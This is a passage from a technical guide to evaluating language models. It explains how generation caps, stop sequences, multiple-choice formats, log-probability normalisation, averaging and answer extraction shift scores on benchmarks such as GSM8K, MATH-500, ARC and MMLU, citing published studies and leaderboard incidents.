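On GSM8K, the gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning modes closed at a cap of 2,048 tokens. On MATH-500, the reasoning mode scored almost 14 points lower at 2,048 tokens and 2.4 points higher at 4,096. The 2.4-point lead could be due to chance, but the deficit at 2,048 tokens is too large for that. Someone who tested only at 2,048 tokens might conclude that reasoning makes the model worse at mathematics.

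To analyse this, Nie and colleagues split the score into finished and unfinished answers. If $F$ is the share of answers that finish within the cap, $\alpha_c$ the accuracy of those answers and $\alpha_t$ the accuracy of the rest, then

$$\text{acc} = F\,\alpha_c + (1-F)\,\alpha_t.$$

On GSM8K with a 512-token cap, 37.4% of the answers with reasoning finished within the cap, and 99.0% of these were correct. Of the answers that did not finish, 31.8% were correct. Together these give the measured score of 56.9% (0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8).

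The formula also shows how many answers would have to finish for reasoning to catch up. Setting the score equal to $A$, the accuracy without reasoning, and solving for $F$ gives

$$F^* = \frac{A - \alpha_t}{\alpha_c - \alpha_t} = \frac{93.1 - 31.8}{99.0 - 31.8} \approx 0.91.$$

About 91% of the answers would have to finish, instead of 37%. This is only a rough estimate, because the two accuracies change with the cap. Answers to easy questions tend to finish first, so $\alpha_c$ will probably fall as answers to harder questions finish too.

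The 31.8% score for unfinished answers depends on an extractor that took the last number in the text if it found no marked answer. Without this fallback, the overall score at 512 tokens fell below 6%. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to truncation, but many finished answers must also have lacked the expected marker, since 37% of the answers finished and nearly all of those were correct.

Nie and colleagues also conclude that larger models lose more from a tight cap. With reasoning on and 512 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B scored 18.4% on GSM8K, compared with 56.9% for Qwen3-8B. But these models belong to different generations, and their other results suggest that generation matters more than size:

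| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K, reasoning on, 512 tokens |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B (120 questions only) | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% |

Within each generation, the larger model did slightly better. The newer models apparently write much longer reasoning, and less than 1% of the 27B model's answers finished. Even with a cap of 4,096 tokens, the 27B model scored 87.5% with reasoning and 98.0% without. Keeping an old cap for consistency may therefore put newer models at a disadvantage.

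### Caps on competition mathematics

Harder problems need a higher cap. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) varied the cap for three small reasoning models on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, a set of 40 questions from another US competition. Two were DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the third, DeepScaleR, is a version of the smaller one with further training. Lower caps reduced accuracy, especially on problems with long solutions, and the size of the loss varied by model and benchmark.

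Hochlehnert and colleagues also collected the output lengths that developers had used for their own AIME 2024 results. Most allowed 32,768 tokens, but the developers of the Oat-Zero and LIMR models allowed only about 3,000. These models build on Qwen2.5-Math, which has a short *context window*, the maximum length of prompt and output together. In their own tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues limited models of this family to 4,096 tokens. It is fair for such a limit to lower a model's score because it is part of the model, but readers should know about it.

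Even a cap of 32,768 tokens can truncate responses, and how often it does depends on the benchmark. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports truncation rates at this cap for eight models. The rates were below 1% for every model on MATH-500, but on AIME they were between 7% and 11% for the four reasoning models and between 0.3% and 7% for the other four.

A model with an 11% truncation rate would probably gain fewer than 11 points from a higher token limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that answers close to the 32,768-token limit were almost always wrong, but longer answers were also more often wrong even when they were complete. Models probably write the longest answers to the problems that are hardest for them, and would get many of those wrong at any length.

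*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) estimates how much truncation lowers the pass rate by multiplying the share of answers that are truncated by the gap in pass rates between complete and truncated answers. On one type of task, 48.5% of the answers from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model from Microsoft, hit the cap, and their pass rate was 45 points lower than that of complete answers. The overall pass rate would therefore be about 22 points higher if truncated answers passed as often as complete ones. The true loss is likely to be smaller, since the truncated answers probably belong to harder questions.

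On another type of task, raising the same model's cap to about 24,000 tokens reduced its truncation rate from 95.7% to 8.1%. At the lower cap, the test had mostly measured whether the model could finish within the token limit.

### Reasoning effort and token budgets

Many commercial reasoning models have a *reasoning effort* setting, such as low, medium or high, which influences how long the model reasons. If an evaluator raises the effort but not the generation cap, more answers may be cut off.

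*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) shows how a generation cap can distort a result. OpenAI's GPT-5 had to add binary numbers of different lengths at medium reasoning effort. Depending on how the prompt presented the numbers, 3% to 25% of its answers ran out of tokens and counted as wrong.

Truncation was most common with numbers of intermediate length, so in three of the four formats accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers got longer. A reader could easily mistake this irregularity for a fact about how the model does arithmetic. Excluding the truncated answers would have raised accuracy by up to 58 points at some lengths, but it would also have introduced a bias by removing the questions on which the model needed the most reasoning.

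Models differ greatly in how well they perform under a tight limit. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports a test of models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on AIME problems, in which each set-up was limited to between 10% and 70% of its best token count. At 10%, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models solved none of the problems, while xAI's Grok solved 83%. Google's Gemini solved 67% with no reasoning but 17% with truncated reasoning.

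The limit is unusual in that it scales with each model's typical answer length, so a wordy model gets more tokens than a terse one. Grok may have done well partly because its typical answers contained a lot of unnecessary text. The results still show that the ranking at full length does not predict the ranking under a tight limit.

Developers can also train a model to write less. According to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 62.4% over several benchmarks with a cap of about 8,000 tokens. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, 93.3% of its answers hit the limit and its average fell to 31.9%. Two versions trained to be brief scored 61.0% and 62.3% using about 2,000 tokens.

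The original model and the brief versions are about equally accurate when the generation cap is high enough, but a tight cap could separate their scores by up to 30 points. The gap might be a little smaller in practice, because some answers can exceed 2,048 tokens even when the average is 2,000.

### Limits the evaluator did not choose

Evaluators often run open models through a hosting company, which may have limits of its own. The longest answer a model can actually give is

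$$L_{\text{effective}} = \min(L_{\text{requested}},\; L_{\text{host}},\; W - |x|,\; r\,t),$$

where $L_{\text{host}}$ is the host's limit, $W$ the context window, $|x|$ the length of the prompt, $r$ the speed in tokens per second and $t$ the time allowed. The third term means that long few-shot examples leave less room for the answer.

Epoch AI encountered most of these limits when it ran the same open models through different hosts. Three hosts (SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras) cut answers off below their advertised limits, even though Epoch AI had requested a higher one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to run GPQA-Diamond properly, so Epoch AI excluded the hosts that allowed less.

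A few answers also exceeded the default time limit of ten minutes. At 50 tokens per second, for example, a model can generate only 30,000 tokens in that time, so the limit can cut off an answer on a slow host that would finish on a fast one.

Other hosts returned empty or incomplete answers that had not reached the token limit. A harness that counts only answers at the cap would miss these, so counting answers with no final result is also useful. In one case, the reasoning effort setting never reached the host, and gpt-oss-120B performed the same at all three levels. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that extra reasoning does not help this model.

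Epoch AI also saw occasional "doom loops", in which a model repeats part of its answer until it reaches the limit. No cap can prevent these loops, so even a very high one may truncate a few answers.

### Stop sequences

A good stop sequence appears after every answer and never inside one. Otherwise the harness either cuts the answer short, as a tight cap would, or keeps unrelated text after it.

Both problems occurred in 2023, when Hugging Face added DROP to its Open LLM Leaderboard. DROP is a reading test that requires the model to count, sort or calculate with facts from a paragraph. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the leaderboard's other benchmarks. Hugging Face's blog post about its investigation, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, traces much of the problem to the stop sequence, which was a full stop.

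Using the full stop as a stop sequence cut decimal numbers short. If the answer was 12.25, the harness kept only 12, and no model got any decimal answer right.

The harness also penalised models for following the format of the few-shot examples. After giving an answer, these models left a blank line and began to invent the next passage, and the harness kept everything up to the first full stop in that passage.

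The extra words lowered the score because DROP uses *F1*, a measure of word overlap. It combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, with recall $R$, the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In Hugging Face's example, the correct answer was 10. The model wrote 10 and then began a new passage about a census. After the harness removed words such as "the", seven distinct words and numbers remained. If the 10 had matched, precision would have been 1/7 and recall 1, giving a correct answer an F1 of only 0.25. The actual score was zero because a separate fault in how the harness cleaned up numbers kept the 10 from matching.

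Hugging Face tried a partial repair by cutting the saved outputs at the first line break instead. The new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks, but the repair could not restore the missing decimals. A proper correction required rerunning more than half of the examples, which Hugging Face judged too expensive, so it removed DROP from the leaderboard. The lm-eval code had closely followed the official DROP code, and the full stop was not a mistake in lm-eval.

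GSM8K had a similar problem on the same leaderboard, where one of the stop sequences was a colon. A user gave an example in *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, a discussion on the leaderboard's website. The model had to average three typing speeds. It wrote to add the speeds and "divide by 3:", and the harness ended the answer at the colon. The full output went on to reach the correct answer, 52.

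The leaderboard team replied that it had used lm-eval's original settings so that others could reproduce the results. lm-eval had since removed the colon from its stop sequences, but the team did not have the resources to re-run more than 6,000 models. Until the next version of the leaderboard, models that introduced their calculations with a colon scored lower than equally good models that did not.

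An evaluator can shorten a saved output later but cannot lengthen it without running the model again, so it is safer to generate more text than needed, save all of it and trim it before scoring.

### A tight cap or one that never binds?

A tight cap can be deliberate. Generating tokens takes time and money, and companies that serve models often limit answer length. Nie and colleagues argue that a service has to decide whether to use reasoning before it knows how long the reasoning will be, and that raising the cap until every answer finishes can make the service much slower. The score at a 512-token cap is the relevant one for someone who has to work within that limit.

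However, runs with the same cap can use very different numbers of tokens. Under a cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B used an average of 744 tokens per GSM8K question with reasoning and 153 without. Token use also doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the cap. In the second Qwen3-8B sweep, the cap rose sixteenfold, from 256 to 4,096 tokens, but the average length rose by only a quarter. Reporting accuracy together with the average number of tokens used accounts for compute better than setting an equal cap.

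A cap is also an odd test of how well a model can work within a limit, because the prompt usually doesn't mention the limit. Without that information, the model can't plan its answer to fit, as a student can in a timed exam, and the software cuts off any answer that runs over.

Reasoning cut off by the generation cap can still lead to a correct answer. Nie and colleagues took 106 hard MATH-500 problems on which Qwen3-8B had not finished reasoning after 1,024 tokens. Accuracy was 10.4% when they scored the truncated text as usual. It rose to 35.8% when they passed the unfinished reasoning back to the model and asked for an answer, with a separate allowance of up to 256 tokens. Scores under a tight cap therefore depend partly on whether the model happens to state its answer early.

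Asking for a short answer in the prompt lets the model adapt. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that small models did better than large ones on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems. When Hakim asked for brief answers, for example under 50 words in mathematics, the large models' accuracy on these 115 problems rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell by about 3 points. On the GSM8K problems in the set, the large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead.

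These figures probably overstate the effect. Hakim selected problems on which large models did badly, so almost any prompt change might have improved their scores. The reversal on GSM8K is also based on only 13 problems. Testing all 1,485 problems with both prompts would show whether brevity helps large models in general.

When no response reaches the generation cap, a benchmark measures whether a model can solve a problem given room to finish. This is closer to what most readers mean by ability, though it doesn't penalize a model for using extra tokens, for example by checking its work ten times. It also makes scores easier to compare, because two models that never reach their caps can be compared even if one cap was 8,000 tokens and the other 32,000. If the cap cuts off some responses, both models need the same cap, and the result applies only to that cap.

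*Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends using a separate set of questions to choose the generation cap, raising it until almost no answers are truncated and the score stops improving. The evaluator has to repeat this for each model, benchmark, prompt format and reasoning mode.

Low caps are still in use. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested eight small models on 200 GSM8K problems to measure how much one could gain by choosing the best model for each question. It capped generation at 256 tokens and counted unreadable answers as wrong. The best single model solved 66% of the problems, and 86% were solved by at least one of the eight.

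If the cap cut off wordy models on problems with long solutions, part of that 20-point gap reflects how much each model writes rather than what it can solve. The effect could be large or small, since Qwen3-8B lost about 40 points at this cap in one set-up and 6 in another. The researchers saved the token counts for every answer, so it would be possible to check this.

If a model is not given its token limit, an evaluator can run it once with a large cap and estimate its score at every smaller cap by cutting the saved answers at 256 tokens, 512 tokens and so on, and scoring each version. Plotting accuracy against length for two models then shows where they swap ranks.

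## Scoring multiple-choice questions

In log-probability scoring, the model writes nothing and the harness picks the most probable of the listed options, so a generation cap has no effect. The evaluator must decide how to present the options, how to correct for their length and where to read the probabilities. On ARC-Challenge, the presentation alone can change a strong model's score by 25 percentage points.

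### One question in two formats

An ARC-style question might be "Which metal makes up most of Earth's core?", with the options copper, iron, lead and zinc.

In the *cloze format*, the prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:". The harness appends "copper", computes its log-probability, and does the same separately for each of the other three metals. The options never appear together in the prompt, so their order cannot affect the score.

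In the *multiple-choice format*, the prompt lists the four options, labelled A to D, before "Answer:", and the harness compares the probabilities of the four letters. The model has to recognise iron as the answer and connect it to the letter B.

A *hybrid* format lists the options but scores the full text of each one. Gu and colleagues report that hybrid scores usually fall between those of the other two formats.

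The cloze format became common with GPT-3, which scored much higher with it than with lettered options. A list of options followed by a single letter is unusual text for a base model to continue.

### Why weak and strong models need different formats

Gu and colleagues ran 15 base models in both formats with five examples. These are some of their results on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would score about 25%:

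| Base model | Cloze | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 31.4% | 24.1% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 47.3% | 50.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 49.7% | 27.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.1% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.0% | 93.7% |

Falcon-7B scores almost 50% in the cloze format, so it can clearly pick out some of the correct answers, but it does little better than guessing when it has to give a letter. The format can also reverse a ranking. Falcon-7B is 2 points ahead of StableLM2-1.6B in the cloze format but 23 points behind in the multiple-choice format.

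Biderman and colleagues found an even larger gap for GPT-NeoX-20B, an older base model, on the easier part of ARC. It scored 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% in the multiple-choice format. Its outputs showed that it was not following the multiple-choice format. Biderman and colleagues point out that if lettered options had been standard when the model came out, researchers might have blamed its training data and wasted a lot of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

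Models learn the multiple-choice format during training. Gu and colleagues tracked one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, on MMLU. Its multiple-choice score stayed at chance for about 400 billion training tokens, then rose above its cloze score, which levelled off.

Strong models do worse in the cloze format partly because some questions make little sense without the other options. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, cites a question that asks which item has the greatest mass and offers a puppy as one option. A puppy is the right answer next to a chicken and a lizard, but not next to a horse. Borchmann had GPT-4o sort the questions and estimated that 31% of ARC-Challenge is hard to answer one option at a time. Showing all the options raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 64% to 93%.

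These questions probably don't explain the whole gain. Suppose the model guessed on them in the cloze format and got 93% right once it saw the options. That would add 0.31 × (93 − 25), or about 21 points, out of a gain of 29. The other 8 points or so would have to come from questions that a model could answer one option at a time. In some of these, the correct answer may have an unlikely wording.

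### The kind of task matters too

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the formats on 22 newer models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. These are the average scores without examples on six of their eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.5% | 77.8% |
| MMLU | 40.1% | 63.6% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 39.7% | 69.4% |
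| HellaSwag | 70.8% | 34.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| WinoGrande | 65.6% | 58.1% |

Models score higher in the cloze format on benchmarks that ask for the continuation of a text, which is what language models learn to produce in training. For example, a HellaSwag passage might break off after a man puts bread in a toaster, and in the cloze format the model only has to assign the real ending a higher probability than the false ones. Few-shot examples narrowed the gaps between formats, but even with ten examples, many models still scored lower in the format unsuited to the benchmark.

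On HellaSwag, the advantage of the cloze format seems to disappear in the strongest models. Gu and colleagues measured 89.5% for Llama 3 70B in the cloze format and 89.1% in the multiple-choice format. Qwen2.5-72B did better in the multiple-choice format, at 97.5%. Lee and colleagues' averages may therefore hide large differences between models, although their tests, unlike Gu and colleagues', used no examples.

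### Correcting for length and for unusual wording

In the cloze format, every extra token lowers an option's log-probability, so a raw comparison favours short answers. Evaluators use four scores for an option $a$ and a question $q$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_{\text{none}} &= \log P(a \mid q) \\
s_{\text{token}} &= \log P(a \mid q) \,/\, \text{number of tokens in } a \\
s_{\text{char}} &= \log P(a \mid q) \,/\, \text{number of characters in } a \\
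s_{\text{PMI}} &= \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a \mid u)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the last formula, $u$ is a prompt without the question, such as "Answer:". Subtracting the logarithms is equivalent to dividing the answer's probability given the question by its probability without it. The result, *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer. It corrects for unusual wording as well as for length.

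Suppose a question asks which item has built-in water jets, and two of the options are "Bathtub" and "Whirlpool bath". A model gives them log-probabilities of −4 and −6 with the question, and −5 and −10 without it. The options have 8 and 15 characters, counting the space before each one as Gu and colleagues do.

| Normalisation | Bathtub | Whirlpool bath | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | −6 | Bathtub |
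| Per character | −4 / 8 = −0.5 | −6 / 15 = −0.4 | Whirlpool bath |
| PMI | −4 − (−5) = 1 | −6 − (−10) = 4 | Whirlpool bath |

The per-token score depends on how the model's tokenizer splits the words. If "Bathtub" is 2 tokens and "Whirlpool bath" is 4, the scores are −2 and −1.5, and "Whirlpool bath" wins. If "Bathtub" is 3 tokens instead, its score rises to −1.33 and it wins. Two models that assign the same probabilities can therefore give different answers. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project on multilingual training data, avoids this problem because all the models it compares share a tokenizer.

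lm-eval calls the raw result acc and the length-normalised result acc_norm. Biderman and colleagues describe acc_norm as dividing by bytes, while Gu and colleagues describe it as dividing by characters. For plain English text the two are the same, but an accented letter usually takes two bytes. lm-eval also offers a PMI version, acc_mutual_info.

Normalising scores can matter as much as the choice of format. On HellaSwag, Gu and colleagues measured 62.8% for Llama 3 8B with raw log-probabilities and 81.8% with log-probabilities divided by the answer's length in characters. If a paper reports only "accuracy" on HellaSwag, readers cannot tell whether the score is raw or normalised.

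### Which normalisation works best on which task

Gu and colleagues compared all four options on 15 base models. The table gives the average accuracy and the number of models for which each winning method did best:

| Task | None | Per token | Per character | PMI | Best most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 49.0% | PMI (10 of 15) |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0% | 76.5% | 78.7% | 70.0% | Character (13) |
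| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.8% | 70.5% | None and character (7 each) |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6% | 65.3% | 67.6% | 68.4% | PMI (8) |
| HellaSwag | 57.5% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 61.2% | Character (15) |
| MMLU | 39.5% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 42.2% | PMI (8) |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.0% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 54.1% | PMI (15) |
| PIQA | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 64.1% | Token and character (7 each) |
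| Social IQA (social situations) | 51.5% | 56.2% | 57.4% | 53.0% | Character (13) |

No scoring method works best on every benchmark. PMI raises the raw score by 21 points on OpenBookQA, whose answers often contain unexpected phrases, but lowers it by 7 points on ARC-Easy. The best method can also depend on the model. On ARC-Challenge, PMI did best for most of the weaker models, while normalising per character did best or tied for best for the four strongest.

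For BoolQ, Gu and colleagues recommend no normalisation. The only answers are "yes" and "no", and dividing by characters favours "yes" just because it is one letter longer. For MMLU, they chose character normalisation even though PMI normalisation scored higher slightly more often, because the averages are equal and PMI takes extra computation.

WinoGrande needs no correction for length or unusual wording, because the harness puts each noun into the blank and scores only the text after it, which is the same for both options.

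Picking the best normalisation for each model after seeing the scores raises every model's score slightly, but by different amounts. Fixing one method per task avoids this. Gu and colleagues' fixed choices scored on average at most 1.1 points below the best method for each model.

### Comparing models during training

Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets and keep the dataset whose model scores best. The scoring method can decide which dataset that is. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) scored six Norwegian models, each with 2 billion parameters, in two ways, and the rankings were largely reversed. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web collection, ranked highest under one method and lowest under the other.

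One set-up measured accuracy in the cloze format, while the other measured the probability of the correct answer in the multiple-choice format. They also differed in normalisation and in how they combined tasks, so the format alone may not explain the reversal.

Qian and colleagues tested 26 small models at several points in training to find which settings give the most useful signal. They looked for scores that rose steadily with training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. When only the format differed, the cloze format won 76% of its comparisons and the multiple-choice format won 20%. For three larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters), the figures were 61% and 38%.

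The probability of the correct answer was usually a better guide than accuracy, particularly for small models. That probability can rise gradually before the correct answer overtakes the others and accuracy improves.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria cannot show whether a test measures the right thing. A score could rise smoothly and rank models consistently while reflecting only a narrow skill. Their results support using the cloze format for small models early in training, but they don't establish that its ranking is the correct one.

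If a model can follow instructions, the evaluator can ask it for an answer. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense benchmark in more than 100 languages, uses the cloze format for base models and free generation for instruction-tuned ones.

### Published scores on ARC-Challenge

Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores from evaluations that differ in format, normalisation and number of examples. The last column gives the scores under OLMES, their own evaluation standard.

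| | Open LLM Leaderboard | Llama 2 paper | OLMo paper | Llama 3 model card | OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Format | Cloze | Cloze | Cloze | Multiple-choice | Better of the two |
| Normalisation | Character | Character | PMI | None | PMI for cloze |
| Falcon-7B | 47.9% | 42.4% | 47.5% | – | 49.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | – | – | – | 78.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
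| Llama 2 13B | 59.4% | 49.4% | – | 67.6% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2% | – | – | 78.6% | 79.3% |

Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on the leaderboard, which used the cloze format, and 78.6% on Meta's model card, which used the multiple-choice format, though both scores are labelled 25-shot. Its lead over Llama 2 13B is less than one point on the leaderboard and 11 points on the model card.

Developers have also switched formats between generations of a model without saying so. Their reports rarely state the format, so Borchmann re-ran the models in both formats and checked which result matched the published score.

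| Model | Published score | Re-run, cloze | Re-run, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4% | 57.4% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.9% | 64.2% | 91.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.7% | 59.9% | 83.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3% | 70.7% | 91.8% |

Llama's published scores rose by 35.5 points from one generation to the next. In Borchmann's re-runs, the improvement was 6.8 points in the cloze format and 11.7 in the multiple-choice format. Matching published scores to re-runs is only indirect evidence of which format was used, but the matches are convincing because each model's scores in the two formats differ by more than 20 points.

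OLMES requires evaluators to run both the lettered-option and cloze formats and report the higher score. This lets weak and strong models appear in one table without penalising either for an unsuitable format. But scores can then rise sharply when a new version of a model learns to use lettered options. Under this rule, OLMo-7B scores 46.4% and its successor, OLMo-7B-0424, scores 66.9%. In the cloze format alone, they score 46.4% and 51.2%. Publishing both scores would let readers see how much of the gain came from the change of format.

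Small changes to the prompt affect scores much less, at least within OLMES. Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation after the letters, replaced "Answer" with "Correct answer" and swapped three of the five examples. Across five models and three benchmarks, averaging over these versions changed the score by at most 1.4 points.

### Reading the letter in the right place

The multiple-choice format usually needs no length correction, because each answer letter is a single token. But the harness has to look for the right token in the right place. In Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, an "A" at the start of a line is a different token from an "A" after a space. OLMES puts a space before each letter in the list of choices so that its token matches that of the same letter after "Answer:".

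A chat template can cause a much larger error. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a test of Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions with four methods:

| Method | Prompt | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | Chat template | 0 | 77.2% |
| Free generation | Chat template | 5 | 75.2% |
| Log-probability of the options | Plain text | 5 | 75.8% |
| Log-probability of the letters at the first scored position | Chat template | Not stated | 21.1% |

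Three of the methods gave scores within two points of each other. The fourth relied on the model's reply beginning with the answer letter, which the chat template did not ensure. The harness still compared the probabilities of the four letters at that position and recorded the most probable letter as the model's answer.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways first-token scoring can go wrong. The model may begin with other words and give its letter later, or it may begin with "A" as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C", which the harness counts as option A. The proposed remedy is *prefilling*, which means writing the start of the model's reply so that a letter naturally comes next.

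The score of 21.1% is slightly lower than guessing would normally give on 1,000 questions. The harness may have picked the same letter nearly every time, one that was correct for about 21% of the questions. Counting the chosen letters would show whether this happened.

The size of the error depends on the model. In follow-up tests, the gap between free generation and reading the letter behind a chat template was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. The tests did not isolate the reason for this difference, so readers cannot apply a fixed correction to other models.

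An evaluator can catch such errors by adding up the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. If four letters together receive 0.1%, the harness is ranking answers that the model would almost never give. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) uses this kind of check on prompts that quote a multiple-choice question and then ask for one of five numbers. The most probable next token was often an answer letter, which suggests that the models were responding to the quoted question instead of the request for a number.

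### The order of the options

When options are lettered, a model's choice can depend on their order, a problem the cloze format avoids. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, asked four instruction-tuned models for an answer, asked again as they moved the options through every position in turn, and counted how often the chosen answer changed at least once.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU answers that changed | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge answers that changed |
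|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

In every case, the share of answers that change is somewhat higher than the share that are wrong. Many of the changes probably occur on questions where the model is unsure. Some answers become right and others become wrong, so the overall score can stay fairly stable even though individual answers change.

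Hiding the other options removes the effect of order, but a model then cannot judge an option such as "all of the above", which refers to the others. Hanna and Feng also had the models rate each option separately from 0 to 100. On 78 MMLU questions with options of this kind, this lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 points compared with asking directly. The cloze format has the same limitation because it also hides the other options.

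A simple check is to rerun the test with the options reversed, as in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026).

### Averaging over questions or over subjects

Even when two evaluators agree on every answer, they can report different MMLU scores. The test has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects of unequal size. A *micro average* gives every question the same weight, while a *macro average* gives every subject the same weight. If subject $s$ has $n_s$ questions and the model gets a share $a_s$ of them right, then

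$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_s n_s a_s}{\sum_s n_s}, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{57}\sum_s a_s.$$

The difference depends on whether the model does better or worse in large subjects:

$$\text{micro} - \text{macro} = \frac{\text{Cov}(n_s, a_s)}{\bar{n}},$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of questions per subject, about 246, and the covariance is taken over the 57 subjects. If accuracy is unrelated to subject size, the two averages are equal. In an invented test with 900 law questions and 100 geography questions, a model that gets 50% of the law and 90% of the geography right has a micro average of 54% and a macro average of 70%.

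Biderman and colleagues consider the micro average correct because MMLU's official script uses it. They say the choice changes scores by several percentage points, but give no figures. Gu and colleagues use the macro average, as Meta did for Llama 3, because it better reflects the range of subjects. They found little difference between the two averages.

Gu and colleagues' results for 15 base models support the lower estimate. In the multiple-choice format, the largest gap between macro and micro averages was 1.6 points, for OLMo-7B-0424 (54.4% macro, 52.8% micro). In the cloze format, no gap was larger than 0.5 points. Other models could show larger gaps, but a difference of several points does not seem typical.

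A gap of 1.6 points can still affect a close comparison. Llama 2 13B leads OLMo-7B-0424 by 1.4 points on the macro average and 2.7 on the micro average.

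## Reading and checking answers in mathematics

Most mathematics benchmarks have no lettered options, so the harness has to extract the model's final answer and compare it with the reference. Either step can fail even when the model's solution is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic answer checking, cites evidence that extraction alone can change MATH scores by up to 10 points.

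### Finding the final answer

Most extractors look for a number after a marker (GSM8K's own solutions use four hash signs), an expression in a LaTeX box, or the last number in the text. Here is what each rule finds in four invented endings to the problem about Janet's ducks, where the right answer is 18:

| End of the response | After the hash signs | In a box | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| `9 × 2 = 18. #### 18` | 18 | Nothing | 18 |
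| `9 × 2 = 18. #### $18` | Nothing | Nothing | 18 |
| She makes $\boxed{18}$ dollars. Check: 18 ÷ 2 = 9. | Nothing | 18 | 9 |
| She makes 20 dollars, not 18. | Nothing | Nothing | 18 |

A dollar sign alone can make the hash-sign rule miss a correct answer. The last-number rule misses a correct answer if the model checks its work afterwards, because the rule then picks up the 9. It can also credit a wrong answer, as it does when the model concludes that Janet makes 20 dollars. Crediting a wrong answer is probably the rarer error in arithmetic, since a number picked by mistake seldom equals the reference answer.

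Small details of the scoring code can also affect whether an answer gets credit. In Oumi, a toolkit for training models, the strict GSM8K rule accepts only digits, full stops and commas after the hash signs, with an optional minus sign in front. To save time, XTuner searches only the last 300 characters of a response, or about 50 words, so a model that correctly marks its answer with the hash signs and then checks it at length could get no credit in strict mode.

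### Different scores from the same outputs

To isolate the effect of the extractor, an evaluator can save a model's outputs and score them several times. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a test of this kind with Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions:

| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |
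| Number after the hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Last number | 1,192 | 90.37% |

The rule with the most patterns did worst. It missed at least 472 answers that the last-number rule counted as correct, because its patterns sometimes matched intermediate arithmetic. In Janet's problem, such a rule might stop at "16 − 3 − 4 = 9". The last-number rule also counted 33 more answers as correct than the hash-sign rule, because some responses did not have their final value at the marker.

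The test doesn't show which score is most accurate, because that would require a sample of answers marked by hand. The scores also can't be compared with the 92.0% that the same model reached at the same 512-token cap in the sweep of generation caps, because that sweep appears to have used a different strict rule.

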